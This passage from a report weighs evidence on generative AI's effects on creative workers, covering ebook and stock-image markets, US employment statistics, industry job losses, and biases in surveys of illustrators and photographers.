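Chakrabarty and colleagues call their comparisons associational, but they argue that a general market decline is unlikely because fantasy and horror did not decline. AI spread to that group last and to the smallest extent, and launch revenue for its human-written books rose by 35 per cent. This fits the dilution explanation, but so would a change in fashion that favoured fantasy over other genres. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations because only one of the eight groups is a clear exception.

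They also report that human-written books held about 88 per cent of the top 25 places in the genres and months with the fewest AI books, and about 63 per cent in those with the most. These rankings cover only the books in their sample and are not Amazon's own charts. Part of the difference arises because AI books make up more of the catalogue in some genres and months, so they would take more of the top places there even if each had the same chance of success as before. Still, AI books reached the higher ranks, which they could not have done if readers had ignored them.

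Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, may make dilution worse. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee for unlimited borrowing, so more reading does not bring in more money, and authors share a single fund. In genres where more titles were available through the service, human-written books' lead over AI ones in revenue share was 8.4 percentage points smaller. But these genres may differ in other ways, and the sales data do not separate borrowed books from purchases.

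Human authors of some kinds of genre fiction probably earned less per new book in 2025 than in 2023, but the evidence does not establish how much of the fall AI caused. Reimers and Waldfogel found that ratings for human-written books held steady, which is evidence against a fall in earnings. However, their data cover all categories of ebooks, and a reader can rate a book without having paid full price for it.

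### What buyers gain

When an AI image crowds out a photograph, the photographer loses a sale, another seller gains one, and the buyer presumably gets a picture she prefers. On the stock-image site, average image quality was 10 per cent higher by the 2026 estimates, where quality means how well an image could be expected to sell. The 2025 version found that variety had increased by 28 to 35 per cent. These gains are convincing because every AI image was labelled, so buyers knew what they were choosing.

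Reimers and Waldfogel measured the benefit to readers as *consumer surplus*, the difference between what people are willing to pay and what they do pay. They compared the value of all books released in a year with the value of the human-written books alone. AI books raised consumer surplus by 0.4 per cent in 2023, 3.3 per cent in 2024 and 7.2 per cent in 2025. The gain is small for a market in which releases tripled, because most of the extra books found few readers. The 2025 figure ranges from 3.2 to 9.8 per cent, depending on how readily readers would replace one book with another.

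The estimated effect of LLMs on consumer surplus from books has changed considerably. In the first version of their paper, from January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel suggested that LLMs could eventually raise it by a quarter to a half. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary published in May, gives an increase of about 5 per cent for 2023 to 2025 and about 10 per cent at the highest rate of release. It also estimates that surplus would have fallen by 13 per cent if the quality of new books had declined without any increase in their number. These calculations compare books from before and after LLMs arrived, a different method from the one behind the later figure of 7.2 per cent. In the latest abstract, Reimers and Waldfogel say only that surplus rose "modestly".

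All these estimates assume that readers can ignore bad books without effort. In the formula, every extra title adds to consumer surplus, however poor it is, so the calculation cannot show readers becoming worse off because good books are harder to find. The economics blog Conversable Economist, in *How Is AI Affecting the Quantity and Quality of New Books* (2026), states this condition explicitly, describing the wider choice as a modest gain if readers can easily ignore the low-quality work. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) presents a theoretical model of the opposite case, in which large volumes of AI output clog a market and a tax on that volume makes the market more efficient. The model does not measure how much time real readers waste.

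The calculation for books also assumes that the same human-written books would have appeared without AI. That fits Reimers and Waldfogel's finding of stable human output, but if authors later stop writing because they earn less, readers will lose books, and the estimate leaves out that loss. Because Amazon does not label AI text, some readers may also have bought books they would have rejected had they known. Counting those purchases as benefits overstates the gain to those readers.

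Lower prices account for some of the benefit. In Reimers and Waldfogel's sample, books with AI text cost an average of $7.93, compared with $16.53 for the others. But in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample of genre fiction, readers got more choice with no sign that they paid less per book. Revenue grew faster than the number of copies sold, so the average price paid per copy rose by about 22 per cent (8.9 ÷ 7.3).

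No study has fully compared buyers' gains with creators' losses. Reimers and Waldfogel do not estimate authors' lost income, and Goldberg and Lam do not make a full calculation for images. On the stock-image site, buyers and the platform probably gained more than human artists lost, since total sales rose by 82 per cent, but this does not help the artists who left unless someone compensates them. The gains are also spread thinly across many buyers, while an artist who depended on stock sales may lose a large part of her income.

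The balance could change over time. Goldberg and Lam warn that a shrinking supply of human work would leave less original material for training future models. Buyers would then have fewer new human-made pictures to choose from, and AI-made ones might improve more slowly. Human production on the stock-image site had already fallen by 15 per cent, but the books data show no comparable decline up to the end of 2025.

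## What do national figures on jobs and earnings show?

Studies of freelance platforms and online shops each cover one part of the market. National statistics cover far more people, but they use broad categories and often come out late. In the US, artists' earnings showed no clear fall up to 2024, but the industries that employ many writers and artists have lost more than 200,000 jobs since 2022.

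### Official counts of writers, designers and artists

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that writers and authors held 151,200 jobs in 2022. Its *Careers in Reading* gives 150,700 for 2023, and O*NET OnLine's *New York Employment Trends* gives 135,400 for 2024. Chatbots could have caused the 10 per cent fall from 2023 to 2024, but the figures are weak evidence that they did. Many writers are self-employed, and the Bureau estimates their number from a household survey that includes few writers, so chance differences in who answered could account for much of the change.

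From its 2023 count, the Bureau forecast 158,400 writers' jobs by 2033. From its lower 2024 count, it forecast 140,300 by 2034. Most of the difference comes from the lower starting count rather than a change in the Bureau's view of writers' prospects.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics groups illustrators with painters and sculptors in a single category. That category had 28,900 jobs in 2025, and the Bureau expects about 800 fewer by 2035, a fall of 3 per cent. It expects AI-generated pictures to reduce illustrators' employment in particular, while collectors and museums support demand for other fine artists. The Bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that total US employment will grow by 3.5 per cent over the same decade. The projected fall for artists reflects government economists' expectation of displacement, so it is not evidence that displacement has happened.

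Pay has changed little. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median wage of craft and fine artists at $56,260 in 2024. The 2025 figure is $55,290, a fall of 1.7 per cent, or about 4 per cent after inflation, though in such a small occupation this could easily be sampling error. Graphic designers' median wage rose from $61,300, the earlier figure in MyFuture's *Graphic Designers*, to $62,960 in 2025, roughly keeping pace with prices. About 23 per cent of graphic designers are self-employed, so the wage figure covers most of them, whereas the figure for craft and fine artists does not cover most of that occupation.

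### Artists' earnings and hours

A more direct test is to compare artists by how much AI could affect their work. In *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, a working paper since published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*, Makridis (2025) used US data from 2017 to 2024 to do this. He ranked artistic occupations by their exposure to LLMs and checked whether the more exposed ones fared worse after ChatGPT's release.

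Exposure scores vary widely across creative occupations. Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, puts music directors and composers at about 0.70, special effects artists and animators at 0.54, art directors at around 0.50, craft artists at about 0.27, actors at 0.18 and dancers at 0.04. These examples come mostly from music, film and performance. Eloundou and colleagues' human raters scored writers higher than any of these occupations, so if composers are the most exposed group in Makridis's study, the study leaves writers out.

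Makridis used three kinds of data. The first was the Bureau's survey of workplaces, which covers employees. In these data, earnings in the more exposed occupations grew slightly faster than in the others, but the difference could be due to chance. The more exposed occupations had weaker job growth in 2023 in some versions of the analysis but not in others.

The second source was the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey that includes the self-employed. In this survey, artists in more exposed occupations earned modestly more in 2023, but part of the gain faded in 2024. Their hours changed more clearly, rising from 2022 and staying higher through 2024. Longer hours do not necessarily mean that artists are better off. If annual earnings stay flat while hours rise by 5 per cent, hourly pay falls by almost 5 per cent.

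The third source, a Gallup panel survey of workers from 2023 to 2025, recorded who used AI and for what. About one in four artists used it frequently, compared with one in five workers overall. Artists were more likely than other workers to use it to generate ideas, and they also used it to automate small tasks and gather information. Makridis concludes that AI has so far rearranged artists' tasks without harming their pay. In the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Post-ChatGPT*, he calls the results "somewhat positive" but notes that the margins of error are wide and the data cover only the technology's early days.

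The absence of a fall in earnings is less reassuring than it seems, partly because the Bureau builds each year's estimates from workplaces surveyed over three years. Only about half the responses behind the 2024 figures, and about a sixth of those behind the 2023 figures, came in after ChatGPT's release. The estimates would therefore have understated a sharp fall in 2023.

The comparison group is also a problem. Dancers and actors lost most of their work when theatres closed in 2020 and were still regaining it in the following years. Their recovery could make composers and animators appear to fall behind for reasons unrelated to AI. The 2023 strikes could have had the opposite effect on earnings, since actors, who count as less exposed, went months without film work. The rise in hours started too early for ChatGPT to have caused it, because the chatbot was available for only the last month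 of 2022.

### More than 200,000 lost jobs

Counts of jobs by industry are more recent and look much worse. Politano reports that US creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in the four years to September 2026, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Losses this deep and lasting had previously come only with the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and there is no general recession now. Nearly half of the lost jobs were in film and sound recording. Film and television lost more than 100,000 jobs, almost a third of their workforce, while written publishing lost more than 70,000.

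These figures are grouped by industry rather than occupation, so they are a poor measure of how many writers and artists AI has replaced. Job losses at a film company include carpenters, drivers and accountants, whose work image generators cannot do, and those at a publisher include sales staff. A copywriter who works at a bank counts as a bank employee.

The timing also raises doubts about AI as the main cause. The four years begin shortly before ChatGPT's release, and losses then held fairly steady at 50,000 a year while the models improved greatly. If AI had caused most of the losses, they should have been small in 2023 and much larger by 2026. Politano does find that losses have accelerated in recent months, which would fit with AI adding to a decline that had already begun.

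He names several other causes. Hollywood studios have been merging, and a merged studio needs one marketing department instead of two. Producers have also moved filming abroad, which removes American jobs even if the same number of people work on each series. The 2023 strikes halted production too. These causes could explain much of the loss in film but have little bearing on magazines.

In publishing, newspapers and magazines had been cutting jobs for decades before generative AI, as readers and advertisers moved online. Some of the 70,000 jobs would have been lost anyway, so only losses beyond that earlier trend could count as evidence about AI.

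Competition from social media affects film, television and publishing. People who watch videos by independent creators spend less time on studio productions, and advertisers shift their spending accordingly. Many of those creators are self-employed, so payrolls can shrink even if the number of people making a living from media does not. Some of the videos that compete with studios are now AI-generated, so AI may also contribute to job losses at studios that don't use it.

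Politano points out that media firms are reluctant to discuss their use of AI, partly because they fear public anger and partly because admitting it could weaken their copyrights. Outsiders therefore cannot measure AI's effect on jobs by adding up the layoffs that managers attribute to it, or treat a lack of such announcements as evidence that AI had no effect.

### Did live entertainment escape?

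Politano's main argument for AI's influence is that every part of the digital arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is still growing. Hollywood mergers cannot explain the job losses in graphic design, and the decline of print cannot explain those in streaming. A common cause would be a simpler explanation, and generative AI would fit the pattern because it can imitate anything on a screen but cannot perform in a theatre.

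The argument rules out some explanations, including a general fall in spending on entertainment. But it does not show that AI is the cause, because social media also competes with everything on a screen and much less with concerts. The pandemic also complicates the comparison. Live venues closed in 2020 while streaming boomed, so in 2022 live entertainment was still recovering and film and television were near a peak. Live entertainment would probably have grown faster over the next few years even without generative AI.

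Makridis similarly compared composers and animators with dancers and actors, and found little difference in earnings. The two results are compatible because employment can fall sharply while those who remain earn as much as before. The studies also differ in scope, since Politano counted jobs of all kinds in whole industries up to 2026, while Makridis measured the pay of people in artistic occupations up to 2024.

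A finer comparison within the digital arts would help more. The Pixiv study compared illustrations with comics, which appeared on the same site and faced the same competition from social media. No such comparison exists for national employment, because industry statistics do not separate publishers of picture books from publishers of poetry.

### Copyright industries and the demand for AI skills

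Palmedo, Lutes and Safner (2026), three economists at the US Copyright Office, made a more formal comparison in *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries*. Between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2024, employment in film and sound recording, publishing, and broadcasting fell by 6.0 per cent on average, while employment in other industries rose by 3.9 per cent. This is a fall of about 9.5 per cent relative to other industries (0.940 ÷ 1.039 = 0.905).

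Each of the three industries had an estimated 1,432 fewer workers per state than it would otherwise have had, according to a difference-in-differences analysis. This number is less reliable than the percentages because it compares changes in the number of jobs rather than rates of growth. If restaurants in a state employed 100,000 people and film companies 5,000, and both grew by 4 per cent, restaurants would add 4,000 jobs and film companies only 200. The method would count the difference as a loss to film. The two groups of industries had followed similar paths before 2023, though a statistical test came fairly close to rejecting that assumption.

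Palmedo and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline, and they list the pandemic and the strikes among the complications. Their publishing category also includes software publishers, which may fare very differently from magazines. Official forecasts are hard to use for the same reason. The Bureau expects jobs in the wider information sector to grow by 5.3 per cent by 2035, but that sector covers data and software companies as well as film and books.

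Most of the paper instead examines whether creative industries employ more people in cities where employers want AI skills. The researchers used job advertisements that asked for these skills. A language model had identified the advertisements, and people had spot-checked them. The researchers estimated how employment in the three industries differed when a metropolitan area had three such advertisements in a quarter instead of two.

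An extra advertisement was associated with higher employment for graduates, men and most workers aged 25 to 54. There was no clear relationship for women, and the relationship was negative for people aged 22 to 24. Changes in employment were small or negative overall for workers without a degree. The relationship for the least educated workers became more negative after 2022 in film and sound recording, but their employment rose in publishing.

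These differences are thin evidence that AI assists some people and displaces others. Many of them existed before generative AI, so the new tools cannot have created them. For graduates and men, the positive relationship weakened after 2022. The advertisements also came from the whole information sector, so one from a data-hosting company could count toward the AI demand facing a nearby film studio. A city with many AI vacancies may simply have a strong economy and many graduates, although the analysis adjusted for local wages and employment.

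### How national and platform figures can both be right

Studies of the whole economy mostly find little displacement, as Humlum and Vestergaard did in Denmark. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found no significant change in US job postings or layoffs in exposed occupations, even though the average worker saw a 20 per cent chance of losing their job to AI within two years. Such results provide little information about writers, who hold so few US jobs (fewer than one in a thousand) that half of them could lose their work without a visible change in the national total.

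Even statistics on artists alone could miss the losses on freelance platforms, because the amounts were small. The Upwork writers studied by Hui and colleagues lost about $9 a month after ChatGPT's release. That is roughly $110 a year, or 0.2 per cent of the median wage for craft and fine artists. Most of those freelancers also lived outside the US, so most of the lost income would never have appeared in US data.

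National figures can also miss larger losses, because payroll data omit the self-employed and averages omit people who have left the occupation. In an invented country with 1,000 illustrators, 420 are employees earning £40,000 a year each and 580 are freelancers earning £20,000 on average. When clients start to use AI, 80 freelancers who each earned only £5,000 leave the occupation, and the other 500 each lose a tenth of their income.

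| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrators on payrolls | 420 | 420 | 0% |
| Average pay of employees | £40,000 | £40,000 | 0% |
| Average income of freelancers | £20,000 | £20,160 | +1% |
| Average income of all illustrators | £28,400 | £29,217 | +3% |
| Total income of freelancers | £11.6m | £10.1m | −13% |

Every freelancer in this example is worse off or has left the field, yet average income rises. A payroll survey would record no change. Only total income, or a study that followed the same people over time, would show the loss.

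The American Community Survey does include freelancers, and Makridis found no fall in earnings there either. This is the best national evidence against large losses up to 2024. But the survey assigns each person to one main occupation and adds up income from all their jobs. An illustrator who loses commissions and teaches more classes to make up the money may report longer hours and the same earnings. Makridis's findings are consistent with this, but also with illustrators getting more commissions at lower fees. If an illustrator's main job becomes teaching, the survey no longer counts her as an artist.

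Broad occupational categories also hide changes in particular kinds of work. Teutloff and colleagues, for example, found a relative fall of 59 per cent in job posts for "About us" pages. If short, formulaic texts made up 5 per cent of all paid writing, a fall of that size would reduce the total by only about 3 per cent, less than the random variation in the official count of writers.

An occupation can also keep its name while the work changes. A translator who now corrects machine drafts is still a translator in the employment statistics, even if she earns less per page and no longer enjoys the job. Sociologists have taken up this subject in *Work and Occupations*. *You Sneak the Human Back in* (2026) examines how automatic translation affects translators' creative freedom and professional identity, and *GenAI and Creative Labor* (2026) addresses how people value creative work and who adopts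 AI.

Timing accounts for some of the remaining gap. A client can stop commissioning blog posts immediately, but employers rarely cut salaries and usually begin by leaving vacancies unfilled. Commissions should therefore fall first, then hiring, then pay. Makridis's results for 2023 fit this order, with weaker job growth in some estimates and steady earnings, but they are too uncertain to confirm it. Palmedo and colleagues describe the same results as "employment reductions", although Makridis describes only slower growth.

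In *The Art in Artificial Intelligence*, Vu and Laghaei (2026) examined which of Canada's 690,000 creative-sector workers might be at risk. They classed 36 per cent as highly exposed to AI and unlikely to benefit from its help, compared with 29 per cent of all workers. They still expect AI to assist most creative occupations more than it replaces them, and they see the main danger in its use by people outside those occupations. If a marketing manager generates a picture for a leaflet instead of hiring an illustrator, official statistics still count the manager under marketing and do not record the illustrator's lost commission.

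## What can surveys of writers and illustrators tell us?

Surveys reach many freelancers whom payroll statistics leave out, and organisers can ask them directly whether they have lost work to AI. But the results depend heavily on who answers. In one recent survey, 85 per cent of visual artists never used generative AI in their work, while in another, 87 per cent of creative professionals used AI at work at least occasionally.

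### Who ran the surveys and what they found

Organisations that represent creators ran most of these surveys. The Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, surveyed illustrators in 2025 and 2026. SmarterArticles' *Who Draws the Next Gruffalo* (2026), a blog post, gives some of the 2025 results, and the Beijing newspaper 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026) reports the 2026 results. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* covers a survey by the Association of Photographers, another British body. The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems* describes an earlier survey by the Society of Authors, a union for writers, illustrators and literary translators. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* covers the largest survey, which the Freelance League of Japan ran and which included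 manga artists and illustrators.

Universities and companies have also run surveys. The University of Cambridge surveyed published novelists in the UK. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed artists, most of them in North America. Envato, which sells design materials and AI tools and belongs to the stock-image company Shutterstock, surveyed creatives in 103 countries and territories. *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it* (May, 2026), a sponsored article, reports Envato's results.

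| Survey | Respondents | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Authors, 2024 | 787 in all professions | Illustrators who had lost work to AI | 26% |
| Association of Illustrators, 2026 | 549 illustrators | Lost work because a client chose AI | 46% |
| Association of Photographers, 2026 | About 600 | Lost commissioned work to AI | 58% |
| Freelance League of Japan | 24,991 creative workers | Lost at least a tenth of their income to AI in the past year | 12% |
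| University of Cambridge, 2025 | UK novelists | AI had already reduced their income | 39% |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | 378 visual artists | AI had reduced their income | 54% |
| Envato, 2026 | 1,033 creatives | AI had brought them some financial gain | About 25% |

Part of the variation comes from differences in the questions. An illustrator who has lost a single £200 job to AI counts towards the British 46 per cent, but she would count towards the Japanese 12 per cent only if AI had cost her at least a tenth of her income.

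The British figure is smaller if we count only large losses. Of the illustrators who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the amount, four in ten had lost at least £5,000 in the past 12 months. If the others who lost work were similar, about 18 per cent of all respondents (0.46 × 0.40) lost that much. A £5,000 loss is at least a tenth of income for anyone who would otherwise have earned £50,000 or less. The two countries' results are therefore closer than they look, although a much smaller loss could be a tenth of income for British illustrators who earn little.

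The Association of Illustrators' figure rose from 32 per cent in 2025 to 46 per cent a year later. This does not mean that losses accelerated, because someone who has lost work to AI once can truthfully say so every year afterwards. If the same people answered each time, the share could only stay level or rise, and this increase would mean that about a fifth of those unaffected in 2025 (14 ÷ 68) had since lost work for the first time.

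The two surveys may also have reached different people. In 2026, 60 per cent of respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group had lost work to AI, compared with 36 per cent of the others. The overall figure of 46 per cent implies that about 42 per cent of respondents considered themselves part of such a group. If that share had been only 20 per cent, the overall figure would have been 41 per cent, and the rise would have been 9 points instead of 14.

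### How organisers found their respondents

The Association of Illustrators' survey invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, begins with reduced fees, shorter deadlines and the imitation of artists' styles. The association says the answers will "inform reports, consultation responses, campaigning and direct conversations with government". It also asks for replies from people whom AI has not affected, but an illustrator who has lost commissions has more reason to spend ten minutes on the questions.

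The invitation also asked recipients to pass the survey on to agents, teachers, graduates and creative networks. Nobody knows how many people saw it, so the response rate is unknown. The invitation said that the evidence would become stronger as more illustrators responded. More replies reduce random error, which would be about 4 percentage points either way in a random sample of 549, but they do not correct for any tendency of affected people to reply more often. The same is true of the 24,991 replies in Japan.

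Envato asked creatives how they used AI out of the opposite concern. Hichame Assi, the president of Shutterstock, told May that public debate was "all hype or doom" while people "in our community" were quietly using AI on client work. If Envato recruited mainly among its own customers, it will have missed many people who refuse AI or have left the trade, since they have little reason to buy from a company that sells AI tools. The survey's most credible result is that only one in four respondents had gained financially, because that is the result least useful for selling those tools. The share who actively avoided AI also rose, from 3 per cent in 2025 to 8 per cent in 2026.

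Surveys also get different results because they define AI use differently. Digital Camera World's *Study shows 83% of photographers use AI* describes a survey of 401 professionals and hobbyists by VSCO, which sells photo-editing software. The 83 per cent includes people who use AI that does not generate pictures, whereas Jiang and colleagues asked only about generative AI.

Academic surveys can have the same problem with recruitment. Jiang and colleagues found 35 respondents through an artists' convention and trusted contacts, and the other 343 online, starting from the first author's social network. They checked the online recruits' portfolios or other evidence, so they could be fairly confident that respondents were professionals. But 99 per cent of respondents disliked generative AI. AIhub's *Understanding artists' perspectives on generative AI art and transparency, ownership, and fairness*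 (2025) describes an earlier survey in which 44 per cent of artists considered it a positive development for art, 61 per cent considered it a threat to artists' livelihoods, and 22 per cent acknowledged both benefits and risks. Opinion may have hardened since, but probably not by that much. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that describing their study as one about AI's effects on the workplace may have attracted people with strong negative views.

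A survey on a broader subject than AI gives people with strong views about AI less reason to take part. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) reports on such a survey by Hire an Illustrator, which asked 1,500 illustrators worldwide about their work, money and lives. It found that income growth was slowing, which supports the associations' account of a weak market but does not show how much of the weakness AI caused.

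### The photographers who did not reply

The Association of Photographers has about 3,000 members, of whom about 600 answered in 2026. The 58 per cent who had lost work to AI are therefore about 348 people. The share of the whole membership depends on *q*, the percentage of the other 2,400 who had lost work:

share of all members = 0.2 × 58 + 0.8 × *q*

The share of members who had lost work would be 11.6 per cent if none of those who did not respond had lost work, and 91.6 per cent if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but we cannot tell from the survey where the true share lies between them. If a quarter of the members who did not respond had lost work, for example, the share would be 31.6 per cent, a little over half the published figure.

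Even the number of members is a poor guide to how many people could have lost commissions. The Association of Photographers' press release *Brave New World?* (2026) includes students, agents, businesses and college courses among the association's 3,000 members. If few of them replied, the response rate among working photographers was higher than 20 per cent. The Society of Authors had a much lower response rate of about 6 per cent at most, since it received 787 replies after surveying its 12,500 members "and other authors", according to Theatre Full Stop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators*.

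Earlier results also suggest that the photographers' figure depends on who replies. In September 2024, 30 per cent of respondents had lost commissioned work to AI, according to 1854 Photography's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves*. The figure was 58 per cent in early 2025 and the same a year later. AI models improved throughout this period, so it is hard to see why losses would spread to so many photographers in five months and then to no more in the next twelve. A change in who responded or in how the question was worded is a more likely explanation.

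### Why losses and incomes both rose

Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* puts the average loss among photographers at £14,400 in the 2025 survey and £34,900 in 2026, a rise of 142 per cent. Yet PetaPixel reports that respondents' income rose by 10 per cent. In its press release, the association misreported the rise in losses as "income is down by 142%", which is impossible because income cannot fall by more than 100 per cent.

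Losses and incomes can rise together because a loss is the difference between what someone earned and what they would have earned without AI. A photographer whose income rose from £40,000 to £44,000 may still have lost a £35,000 advertising campaign to AI. But if that were typical, photographers' incomes would have nearly doubled in a year without AI.

A better explanation is that very few people put a figure on their losses. PetaPixel gives the total as "£1,012 million ($1.4M)", which, judging by the dollar amount, should be £1.012 million. Dividing that by the average loss of £34,900 gives 29 people, so the average would rest on about one in twelve of the photographers who had lost work. Shared among all 600 respondents, the total comes to about £1,700 each, which is easy to reconcile with a rise in average income. With so few answers, one photographer who lost a £200,000 contract would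 account for almost £7,000 of the average.

PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* gives a loss of £104.7 million across the association's membership, about a hundred times the total that photographers reported. That figure is the average loss of £34,900 multiplied by 3,000 members, as if every member had lost that amount, including the students and the respondents who reported no loss.

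The photographers who answered in 2026 may also have differed from those who answered in 2025. The average number of commissioned images each respondent licensed fell from 10,500 to 4,800, a fall of 54 per cent, although the association reports 65 per cent. If the same people had earned 10 per cent more from less than half as many images, their income per image would have more than doubled. Photographers who have left the profession are unlikely to answer, which raises the average income of those who do.

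The Association of Illustrators reported illustrators' 2026 losses as the share of people above certain amounts, which is more useful than an average because one very large loss barely affects it. More than half of those who could estimate their loss put it at £2,500 or more, and four in ten at £5,000 or more, so the typical loss was between £2,500 and £5,000. Nearly a quarter had lost at least £10,000. A few large losses could have pulled the 2025 average of £9,262, which SmarterArticles reports, well above what most affected illustrators lost that year.

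### What respondents can and cannot know

Illustrators sometimes know that they lost a job to AI, because the client told them or because a generated picture appeared where theirs would have been. More often, the client stops calling. A magazine that used to commission an illustrator twice a year may now generate its pictures, and surveys miss that loss if she never finds out why the work ended.

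Other mistakes make the losses look larger. An illustrator may blame AI when the client has run out of money. Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration* describes one illustrator who was busier than ever and another who was considering leaving the field after 16 years. Its contributors named cut budgets and closed publications among the causes of the weak market. The Association of Illustrators cautions against attributing all its members' difficulties to AI. More than half of its respondents had earned less from illustration over the past 12 months, and 22 per cent had lost more than half their illustration income, but these figures include losses from every cause.

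Several people can also report the same lost job. Suppose four illustrators compete for a £2,000 book cover and the publisher decides to generate it with AI instead. All four may report losing £2,000, which adds up to £8,000, although only one of them would have got the commission.

Respondents know even less about whether AI companies trained models on their work. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports that 77 per cent of 13,574 members of a British royalty-collecting society did not know. In the Cambridge survey, 59 per cent of novelists said they knew that companies had used their work without permission or payment. Novelists may have been better able to check, but the difference also suggests that some respondents reported beliefs they had not verified.

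Some survey results reflect only opinions. Cambridge found that 85 per cent of novelists expected AI to reduce their future income, and in Queen Mary University of London's *Survey Key Findings*, 73 per cent of creative workers believed that generative AI was changing the quality of work in their industries. Such beliefs may influence who enters or leaves a profession, but they are not evidence of what anyone has earned.

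### "Brave New World?" and the growth of a statistic

In January 2026, five organisations representing illustrators, photographers, authors, musicians and performers published a joint report, *Brave New World? Justice for Creators in the Age of Generative AI*. It combines surveys they had already run. Isabelle Doran, who heads the Association of Photographers, said in London Freelance Branch's *For the future of humanity* that the organisations knew a government report was coming and were concerned about how it would represent the creative industries.

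Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* describes evidence from more than 10,000 creators, while the photographers' press release refers to 80,000, which is the number of people the organisations represent, not the number who answered. Combining the surveys does not remove their biases, since each relied on people who chose to reply.

One result became more dramatic as publications repeated it. MLex's *Generative AI leading to new kind of industrial collapse* (2026) reports that a third of illustrators had lost commissions to AI. The Independent's *Nearly three-quarters of musicians fear AI will threaten their careers* describes one in three creative jobs as "at risk", while Graphic Competitions' *Justice For Creators In The Age Of Generative AI* reports that one in three creative jobs is already gone.

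The share of illustrators who have lost work to AI can be much larger than the share of work lost. Suppose 100 illustrators each expect 20 commissions a year, and 32 of them each lose one to AI. About a third of the illustrators have lost work, but total commissions have fallen by only 1.6 per cent (32 ÷ 2,000), and nobody has lost a job.

### Changes that other data miss

Surveys are most reliable about what respondents saw for themselves. Illustrators usually know what a client asked them to do, even if they may not know why a client stopped commissioning them. In the Association of Illustrators' 2026 survey, 62 per cent had received AI-generated images in a brief or visual references, and 36 per cent had been asked to copy, alter or redraw one. Clients had pressed 31 per cent to accept lower fees and 27 per cent to work to shorter deadlines. The exact percentages are uncertain for the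 same reasons as before, but about 340 people had received AI-generated images from clients, so the practice is not rare. Jiang and colleagues found similar results for deadlines, with 33 per cent of artists reporting shorter ones and 65 per cent reporting no change.

*Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) notes that comics artists in the British survey had also been hired to redraw or refine AI art. This work resembles the translator's task of correcting a machine draft. A job count records one commission whether the illustrator creates the picture or corrects an AI-generated one.

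The same change can happen inside a salaried job. SmarterArticles retells a report from *The Straits Times* about Ain Moses, a 25-year-old Malaysian who joined a publisher as an illustrator but ended up writing prompts for an image generator and tidying up the results. Her job title and contract stayed the same, so employment statistics would have shown no change until she resigned.

Surveys can also connect a person's different sources of income. Some novelists in the Cambridge survey had lost other work that helped them afford to write fiction. A novelist who pays her rent by copywriting may publish as many books as before while her total income falls, so book sales figures would not reveal her loss.

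AI can also add unpaid work. One artist told Jiang and colleagues about having started to record how most pictures were made, as proof against false accusations of using AI. Others described sharp differences between clients. An illustrator said that publishers firmly prohibited AI while advertisers were less strict. Artists whose superiors encouraged them to use AI tended to have more formal employment. Some freelancers sought out clients who opposed AI, and one printmaker had gained customers who wanted handmade work.

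## How does the framing decide what gets measured?

Surveys of illustrators depend on who replies, but even complete and accurate records would not settle whether AI replaces illustrators or assists them, because researchers first have to decide what to count. That decision often follows from how they first describe AI. Researchers who see AI as a tool tend to study the people using it, while those who see it as a rival tend to study the work that clients still buy from people.

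### From a description to a result

The way AI is described suggests a question to researchers, who must then choose a unit (a task, a worker, an occupation or a market), an outcome, a comparison group and a time span. Under the tool framing, the natural question is whether the tool helps. The unit is then a person doing a task, the outcome is speed or quality, the comparison group is similar people without the tool, and the study can take a single afternoon. Noy and Zhang's experiment with ChatGPT had this design. It could measure effects on participants' speed and quality but not lost commissions, because the experimenters gave everyone two pieces of work.

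Under the substitute framing, researchers measure whether clients still hire people. Demirci and colleagues therefore counted job posts for writing and manual work, and compared the two for months after ChatGPT's release. They could find out whether writing posts had risen or fallen, but not whether copywriters now wrote better articles in half the time, because job posts contain no information about the speed or quality of the work.

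A third framing treats AI-made works as competing with human-made ones in the same market. The table shows what researchers usually count under each framing.

| Framing | Usual unit | What researchers count | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Occupation | Job posts, contracts, employment and pay, compared with less exposed trades | Better or faster work by people who keep their jobs; sales of finished works |
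| Tool | Task or worker | Speed, quality and output, with and without AI | Clients who stop hiring; people who have left the trade; fees that fall once everyone has the tool |
| Market competition | All works on sale in a market | Sales, revenue and attention for human-made and AI-made works | Commissions, hours worked and income from other sources |

The comparison group can change a result even when the unit and the outcome stay the same. Upwork's own research, reported by Axios in 2025, showed that freelancers doing AI work earned over 40 per cent more an hour than freelancers doing other work. Chin and colleagues later compared AI-related posts on Upwork with other posts in the same category and month, and found hourly rates only about 1.5 per cent higher. The dates and definitions differ, but much of the difference between the two figures probably comes from the choice of comparison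 group. A machine-learning engineer earns more than a data-entry clerk for reasons that have little to do with what AI adds to either job.

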